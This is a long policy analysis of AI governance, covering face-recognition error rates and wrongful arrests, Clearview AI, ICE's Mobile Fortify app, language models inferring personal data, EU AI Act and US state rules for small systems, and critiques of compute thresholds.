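Small galleries also produce regular false matches if the operator scans enough people. NIST gives the example of a casino that uses the same false-match rate to look for 500 known cheats. One search in 2,000 would produce a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day, staff would wrongly suspect about five people daily. The casino and the operator of the 10-million-face gallery could use the same model, with the same training compute.

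Operators can reduce false matches by raising the cut-off, but will then miss more of the people they are looking for. The formula overstates the problem for some products, because their developers have found ways to keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows.

### Error rates for different groups

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known early evidence of unequal errors. It tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The programs guessed people's sex and did not identify them, although the study is often cited as evidence about face recognition.

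In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms and found that many produced more false matches for women, East Asian and African people, the old, and the very young. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not produce more false matches for East Asian people.

NIST's explanation of its current tests, updated in December 2025, still shows large gaps between demographic groups. The tests search a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photos. With one algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery wrongly returned another East Asian woman about one time in 16. The equivalent rate for East European men was about one in 1,300, so the error was roughly 80 times as common for East Asian women.

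Part of that difference is because the gallery contained about five and a half times as many East Asian women as East European men, which created more chances for a mistake. Dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery leaves a gap of about 15 times, which is a better measure of the algorithm's contribution.

Age can matter as much as sex or origin. In one-to-one comparisons reported by NIST, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The portraits were good quality, so poor photography does not explain the gap.

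Poor photography explains many misses, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* mentions underexposed photos of dark-skinned people and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short ones. The gaps between demographic groups are much smaller for misses than for false matches. In a criminal investigation, a miss usually helps the suspect, while a false match can put an innocent person in jail.

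The gap in false-match rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. In NIST's gallery tests, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women, while for another no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST attributes the gaps to developers who didn't train on a diverse enough set of faces or didn't train the algorithm to equalise its false-match rates. It advises buyers to test the system on the people they will actually search for and to set the cut-off for whichever group has the most false matches, neither of which requires a bigger model.

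### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026, American police were known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after false face-recognition matches, according to the ACLU announcement *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. The true number is probably higher than either figure, since a defendant may never learn that police used a face search. Nobody has a reliable count of the searches, so these figures don't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

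Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance images through a face-recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up.

Dillon's lawsuit argues that the line-up was not independent evidence. A falsely matched person tends to resemble the culprit, so a witness who compares that person with a few random strangers is likely to choose the lookalike, and the same mistake is then counted as two pieces of evidence. More accurate software would not necessarily solve this, because if the culprit is not in the gallery, it may find a better lookalike.

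The ACLU says police also left out evidence in Dillon's favour when they asked for the warrant. A worker had described the suspect as a regular customer, and licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car near the restaurant. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

Some people have spent months in jail after false facial recognition matches. A Tennessee woman who was held for six months is suing over the conduct of North Dakota police, alleging that they treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). The ACLU describes a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a shorter time, 11 hours, over a carjacking, although video showed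 that the suspect was not pregnant.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's own policy was already to treat face recognition matches as leads, not proof of identity. The ACLU's June list of known cases included none in Kentucky, so Osorio's is probably a sixteenth.

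These arrests required both a false match and a failure by police to check it. Detroit addressed the second problem in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man its officers had wrongly arrested. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition result alone, or go straight from a match to a photo line-up.

Shops make similar mistakes without the safeguards of a court. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and it produced thousands of false matches. Staff confronted customers, banned some and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

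### Clearview AI

More accurate face recognition would reduce wrongful arrests, but also make it easier to identify people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as protesters or journalists' sources. The American company Clearview AI has made this worry much more concrete by copying billions of photos from websites and social media, without asking the people in them, and selling police the ability to search the collection. Ordinary police galleries mostly contain people who have been arrested or have applied for an official document, while Clearview's can include anyone whose picture a friend has posted.

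Several European regulators have ruled that Clearview broke data-protection law. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine the next year, ruling that Clearview's work for foreign police lay outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back.

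American law restricted Clearview less. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric-privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in the database 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. Neither settlement stopped Clearview from serving federal agencies.

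The Dutch regulator said Clearview's gallery held more than 30 billion photos. Converting that many photos into templates with the research network described above would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred times as many as training the network took. The conversion would not count as training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that running a widely used model can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it, so a threshold on training can miss most of a surveillance system's computing.

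### Face recognition in immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use face recognition on the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that they had a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a name and immigration record. The site later reported that the app drew on about 200 million images, that officers did not let people refuse a scan, and that the government could keep the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued over the app and other enforcement tactics. According to their complaint, federal officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

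If the app compared each face with all 200 million images at a false-match rate of one in a million, it would produce about 200 false matches per scan. The Department of Homeland Security says the app uses a high cut-off and searches a limited set of immigration data, which should make the real number much lower. The department hasn't published error rates from street use that would let outsiders check this.

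In an Oregon court case, an officer testified that he had scanned a detained woman twice and the app had returned two different names, so at least one match was false. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland-security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told the committee the agency treated a match as definitive. By his account, an officer could disregard a birth certificate that showed the person was American.

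ICE also pays for Clearview, under a September 2025 contract worth up to $3.75 million that covers investigations of child exploitation and of assaults on officers. Child exploitation cases are among the strongest arguments for the technology, since a face in an abuse video may be the only clue to a victim's identity.

Local limits on live surveillance can be hard to enforce. The AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems* records reports that police in New Orleans received real-time alerts from a private camera network, and that these alerts led to dozens of arrests. A city ordinance allowed face recognition only for specific investigations after a crime.

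### Large models and surveillance

Some surveillance becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends thresholds, lists surveillance, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons among the possible misuses of advanced AI.

Face recognition can identify a person, but someone still has to work out what that person believes, whom they know and what they plan to do. Governments have long collected more messages, calls and camera footage than their staff could examine. A general-purpose model can read messages in many languages, link accounts that seem to belong to the same person, and summarise the results for an official. When the AI company Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could assemble scattered,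 individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Experiments suggest that more capable models are better at inferring personal information from text. Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave language models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer facts such as the users' location, age and income. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got about 85% right with its first guess, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the larger ones did better.

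Documented uses by governments are rarer, and the evidence for them is weaker than for wrongful arrests. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool meant to monitor social media for posts about protests in the West. The tool apparently ran on a version of Meta's Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. In both cases OpenAI could see the requests, but not whether anyone used the finished system.

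This is a valid reason to examine capable models, but it only partly supports the present thresholds. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the EU threshold. That model could already infer a good deal about strangers from their comments. A model above the threshold would do this better, but a government could begin this kind of surveillance without one.

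The extra duties do not necessarily cover surveillance even when a model exceeds the threshold. A police force could use a frontier model to compile a file on every protester in California without causing the deaths, injuries or financial damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

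## Which rules apply to systems below the thresholds

The claim that compute thresholds exempt small systems is mostly false if it means that no law covers them. There is plenty of evidence that the laws covering them are weak or late, but little evidence that this is because large models took up lawmakers' attention.

Laws on data protection and discrimination apply to systems of any size. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to find likely welfare fraudsters, because the law authorizing it breached the right to private life. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in the childcare-benefits affair. European regulators also fined Clearview under data-protection law. But these decisions came long after the harm began, and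 Rotterdam kept scoring welfare recipients until 2021 despite the SyRI ruling.

### Bans and high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's use-based rules apply to systems of any size and begin with the bans in Article 5. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases, and live face recognition by police in public places. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, six months before the duties for general-purpose models. Fines for violating the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaches of the general-purpose model rules.

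The ban on social scoring might cover a model like Rotterdam's. It forbids scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality. Rotterdam's model used language skills and case workers' opinions of people's appearance, which also seem unconnected to fraud. The guidelines are not binding, so a court would have to decide whether the ban applies.

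Despite the ban on live face recognition, police may use it to find a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack, if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. The ban also does not cover searching a gallery for a face from old security footage, the kind of search that led to several of the American wrongful arrests.

The Act treats that kind of search as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas in which systems can be high-risk, including biometrics, employment, access to public benefits, and law enforcement. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and check that the training data are representative enough and do not lead to discrimination. Rotterdam's data would have been hard to defend under that last requirement because they included far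 too few young people. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must have trained staff oversee it, and a public body must also assess the system's likely effect on people's rights before using it.

Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for benefits or help to reduce or reclaim them. Rotterdam's model seems to fit this description even though it only chose whom to investigate, because the city used the investigations to decide whose benefits to cut. The Act exempts systems that only do minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as Rotterdam's did.

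The Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act may not cover the simplest tools, such as the spreadsheet scorecard that some Dutch municipalities used. Data-protection law would still apply.

### The Digital Omnibus delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by 16 months for the standalone systems in Annex III and by a year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities had been slow to form, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

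| Date | Rules based on use | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of Annex III duties, now postponed | Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | |
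| 2 August 2027 | | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Annex III duties apply to new systems | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply | |

Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have started 12 months after those for general-purpose models. The gap is now 28 months.

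Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a company could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool after December 2027 without meeting the new duties. Public authorities' existing systems must still comply by August 2030. Systems that learn from new data may not stay "unchanged", but a model like Rotterdam's could easily go years without a significant design change.

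Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite side, as someone who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem. On either view, the high-risk rules remain mostly the same in substance.

The Omnibus also strengthened some protections. Its ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to image generators of any size. The Omnibus also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. A city can now more easily run the kind of test that Rotterdam wrote and never used, but it is not required to.

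### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold, but it also addressed much smaller systems. It required the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of civil-rights law against discrimination by AI and to report on AI in criminal justice, including face recognition. Other departments had to write guidance on automated systems in public benefits, hiring by federal contractors, and tenant screening.

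The order's strongest provision on small systems required the White House budget office to set minimum standards for federal agencies' own use of AI. The office's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered "rights-impacting" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. Examples included detecting benefit fraud and identifying suspects by their faces. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, look for and reduce discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision and give them a way to appeal. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

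After President Trump revoked the order, the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum kept the basic structure but calls the systems it covers "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and offer appeals. They had until April 2026 to comply. But M-25-21 dropped the specific duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to notify people harmed by a decision.

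Both memorandums applied to federal agencies such as ICE, but not to a city welfare office, a county sheriff or a private employer. When those organizations use AI, most of the federal protection for the people affected comes from civil-rights law.

### The retreat from disparate impact

American civil-rights law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another without adequate justification. Disparate impact matters a great deal for AI because a model can disadvantage women or Black applicants without anyone intending it, and because intent is hard to prove.

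In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising the enforcement of disparate-impact rules and to start removing those rules from their regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination at work, told staff to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for organisations it funds, including many police departments.

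Workers can still sue, however, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and the president cannot repeal a statute. *Mobley v. Workday* has continued without help from the federal government. Workers now have to find their own lawyers and experts, and gather evidence that a federal investigator might have obtained for them.

Someone wrongly flagged by a welfare model is in a worse position. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. That left agencies to enforce the rules against unintentional discrimination (disparate impact), and the current administration doesn't want to. A victim could still argue that the government took away benefits without a fair procedure. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay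 $20 million to settle claims over an automated system that had wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud.

### Colorado

Colorado came closest to an American version of the EU's high-risk rules. Its 2024 AI Act would have required the developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The Justice Department and xAI challenged the law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

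The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Organisations that use such technology must notify people, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, let them correct false data, and offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Developers and users remain liable under the state's older anti-discrimination laws and cannot shift that liability between them by contract.

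The exemptions matter more than the broad list of sectors suggests. Of the systems described earlier, only Workday's hiring software looks clearly covered:

- The law excludes activities related to fraud prevention, which probably exempts a model like Rotterdam's even though public benefits are on the list.
- Criminal justice is not on the list, so the law would not cover COMPAS or police face recognition.
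- Hospitals and health insurers are largely exempt when they provide care or coverage, so the cost-prediction algorithm would at most require a general notice to patients.
- Spreadsheets without machine learning are exempt if they require human analysis, which would probably exclude the Dutch scorecard.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must normally give violators 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems very little for a law that covers employers, landlords and banks across the state. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the civil-liberties group EPIC also criticises the number of exemptions and the lack of a private right to sue.

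Colorado has a separate law on face recognition. Since 2022 it has required government agencies to test the technology and publish a report on its use, and it forbids police to treat a match as their only basis for probable cause. In 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, legislators shelved three bills that would have restricted police access to identifying data, including one on surveillance technology generally.

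### New York City

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and continue using the tool. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't detect the kinds of discrimination that many of the plaintiffs suing Workday allege.

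Very few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law or doesn't use a covered tool.

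The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

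Another law, Local Law 35, requires city agencies to list their own algorithmic tools each year. A later state audit found that the city relied on agencies to report these tools themselves, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### California

California regulates frontier models and has also added rules that cover small systems. Since October 2025, state civil-rights regulations have made explicit that employers can be liable for discrimination through automated systems, and have required them to keep the relevant records for four years. Courts can consider evidence that an employer tested for bias or failed to. From January 2027, privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell people before using automated technology for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, and often to let them opt out.

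In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The word "solely" may limit the law's effect, because an employer could have a manager approve each recommendation. None of these California rules covers a city's welfare-fraud model or a police facial-recognition search.

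### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up the task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

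Congress is considering a narrower limit on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not block general laws, or rules for organisations that use AI. In that form, it would threaten state laws with compute thresholds more than the rules on hiring software. Trahan, whose party will control the House from January, proposed in November to let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one.

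### Two systems under each set of rules

The table shows which duties would apply in early December 2026 if a city ran Rotterdam's model or local police searched a stored gallery for a suspect's face.

| Rules | Welfare-fraud model | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in the EU and US states | None | None |
| EU data-protection and equality law | Apply now | Apply now; police may process face templates only if strictly necessary |
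| EU AI Act bans | Social-scoring ban may apply | Live searches mostly banned; stored images allowed |
| EU high-risk duties | From December 2027 for a new system, August 2030 for an unchanged existing one | Same dates |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | None for a city | None for local police; ICE is covered |
| US civil-rights law | Private lawsuits over race only if discrimination was intentional | Same, plus lawsuits over unlawful arrest |
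| Colorado | Probably exempt from the 2027 law as fraud prevention | 2022 face-recognition law applies |
| California's automated-decision rules | None | None |
| New York City | Agency must list the model in a yearly report | Police must publish a policy on the technology |

The main problem in Europe is the delay before the high-risk rules apply, since they would cover both systems in detail. In the United States, the main problem is that the newest state rules mostly concern employers and businesses, while in both of these cases a government is using the model. Older laws in both places give victims some chance of redress, but only if they discover that a model was involved, which Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not do.

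### Did large models push small ones aside?

The timing offers some support for the displacement claim. The EU can already enforce its rules for general-purpose models but has postponed those for hiring and welfare systems. Colorado weakened its law in 2026, the same year that laws on frontier models took effect in California and passed in Illinois. A dispute over general-purpose models also took up much of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act in late 2023, leaving less time for other issues.

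The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained bans and a high-risk list but no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added that chapter later without removing the rest. The legislators who delayed the high-risk duties in 2026 said they did so because standards and authorities were missing, and in the same regulation they added a ban that covers small image generators. They might not have admitted to being distracted by general-purpose models, but their explanation is plausible, since companies cannot easily comply without technical standards.

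The American evidence also gives little support to the idea that compute thresholds displace rules for smaller systems. Biden's executive order covered both large models and systems that affect people's rights. When Trump revoked it, the federal compute threshold disappeared, but the rules for agencies' own systems survived in a weaker form. California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. New York City has struggled to enforce its law on automated hiring largely because the law defines the tools it covers narrowly and relies on complaints, and both features predate the state's frontier law.

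General opposition to regulation explains more of Colorado's retreat than compute thresholds do. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to worries about overregulation, federal pressure on the states and the European delay. Similar pressure helped defeat California's first frontier bill and weaken New York's. The frontier laws may have survived more easily because they impose costs on a handful of AI companies, while Colorado's original law would have affected employers, banks and landlords throughout the state. If so, repealing every compute threshold would not have saved Colorado's original law.

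Concern about catastrophe also does not seem to make the public care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about harms such as bias. However, the study measured public opinion, and a legislature with a few weeks left in its session may behave differently.

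Work on frontier models could still have displaced other work inside governments, for example if a regulator assigned its few technical experts to them instead of to writing standards for hiring software. Staffing records or negotiators' accounts could show this, but without such evidence it is conjecture.

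## Does a compute threshold assume that scale causes danger?

Critics of compute thresholds attribute roughly this argument to the lawmakers who adopted them:

1. Training a model with more compute makes it more capable.
2. A more capable model is more dangerous.
3. Therefore the law should pay most attention to the models trained with the most compute.

The claim that danger comes from scale is false for AI systems as a whole. Rotterdam's welfare model could do only one task, and did it badly, but the city used it to investigate people who had done nothing wrong. Lawmakers can still support a compute threshold on the narrower claim that, among general-purpose models, those trained with the most compute are the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. Defenders of thresholds rely on this narrower claim, though critics often argue against the broad one.

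The European Commission's explanation is closer to the narrow claim. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical policy paper from the language-model developer Cohere, quotes the Commission as saying that the capabilities of models above the threshold are "not yet well enough understood" and could pose systemic risks. Cohere replies that compute is only one influence on capability, and capability only one influence on risk. It compares using compute thresholds to judging an electrical hazard by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire.

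### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

The most detailed criticism is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist, led Cohere's research arm at the time, and two of the small models the essay praises were Cohere's. It isn't obvious whether Cohere would benefit commercially from opposing thresholds, since high thresholds mainly burden its larger rivals.

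Hooker mainly disputes the first step, from compute to capability. Developers can get more from the same compute by cleaning their data, choosing a better architecture or using distillation. They can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or look things up, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon, with 180 billion.

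Training compute, however, depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly than the models' sizes suggest.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Formulas called "scaling laws" predict how a model's average error in guessing the next token falls as compute grows. But regulators care about more specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and these often improve irregularly. According to Hooker, programming ability has grown fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have grown erratically. Hooker adds that researchers often base their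 scaling laws on fewer than 100 models. Hooker concluded that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

This is a better argument against the exact numbers than against examining the largest models. If nobody can predict what a model trained with ten times more compute will be able to do, a government has a good reason to require the developer to test it.

Hooker rejects the second step as well. Two models trained with the same compute fall into the same legal category, even if only one has had safety training. Risk also depends on the product around a model, including its tools and any other models it works with. The EU can answer the point about safety training, since it treats safeguards as a way to comply with its rules, not as grounds for exemption. It has no equally good answer to the point about products, because a developer may not know what other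 companies will build with its model.

When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and Hooker expected the EU threshold to affect only a handful. Hooker complained that the thresholds were precautionary, because they prepared for harms from future models while models already in use produced biased and false statements. In early 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which met the American threshold. The complaint is still relevant, but precaution is reasonable if the harm could be very large and hard to reverse. Hooker is more persuasive in demanding that governments say which future harms they have in mind.

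Hooker also concedes that scale makes some problems worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorise more rare details from their training data, which can leak private information. Hooker points out that both effects appear in models far below the legal thresholds. A government mainly worried about toxic text or leaks would therefore have chosen a much lower threshold.

### Context instead of compute

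Dinah van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025) argues against thresholds on human-rights grounds. Van der Geest, who works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, denies both that more compute reliably gives more capability and that more capability means more harm. One hypothetical example is a government using a small language model to screen asylum applications, where a biased or unexplained decision could deny someone protection. Van der Geest also cites the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, but blames the algorithm more than the evidence supports.

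The asylum example shows that a small model can do great harm, but the AI Act does include asylum decisions in its high-risk list. The duties for systems on that list don't apply yet. Van der Geest discusses the Act's compute threshold without mentioning the list.

Van der Geest also ties compute thresholds to "doomer" narratives, which put speculative existential threats ahead of AI's current harms. This may be true of some supporters, but their motives don't show whether thresholds work. Van der Geest would still keep compute as "one input among many", a less radical proposal than the criticism of the underlying assumptions suggests.

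Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. They compare experienced drivers taking large Ford pickup trucks through a narrow street at 10 miles per hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The pickups are more powerful, but the Fiats are more dangerous. Frazier and Reddie think regulators would learn more from a model's training data and intended use than from its compute. For example, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may make mistakes in a rural African clinic, however large it is.

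Traffic law uses both approaches. Speed limits apply to Fiats and pickups alike, but drivers of the heaviest lorries also need a special licence, partly because their crashes do more damage. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a rough proxy for capability in "edge-cases" such as autonomous scientific discovery and synthetic biology. The frontier laws were written for cases close to these, so this concession supports much of the argument for compute thresholds. Frazier and Reddie would also let a compute threshold trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses.

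Governor Newsom objected to the argument's conclusion in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model without considering whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

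Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53. That law also has a threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves out small specialised models, but it requires less of developers. His objection to counting compute was evidently not strong enough to stop him from signing it.

### Critics who blame scale itself

Other critics think that large models are harmful because they are large. The best-known statement of this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It argues that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. It also argues that datasets scraped from the internet have become too large for anyone to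 document and over-represent dominant views. The paper recommends selecting and documenting data carefully. Its concerns do not include biological weapons or a loss of control over AI.

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 she and her co-authors responded on DAIR's website to an open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They argued that regulation should address companies' present actions, through transparency and accountability, rather than imagined powerful minds. Their statement did not discuss compute thresholds, which no law yet contained.

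The following month the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a brief arguing that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. Gebru was among the signatories. Some of the people most concerned about present harms wanted the Act to regulate large models, though the brief did not propose using training compute to identify them.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues extend the criticism of scale to datasets of images and captions. They describe a widespread belief that enough data will make up for poor selection, and argue that commitment to scale concentrates power in a few companies at the expense of consent and justice.

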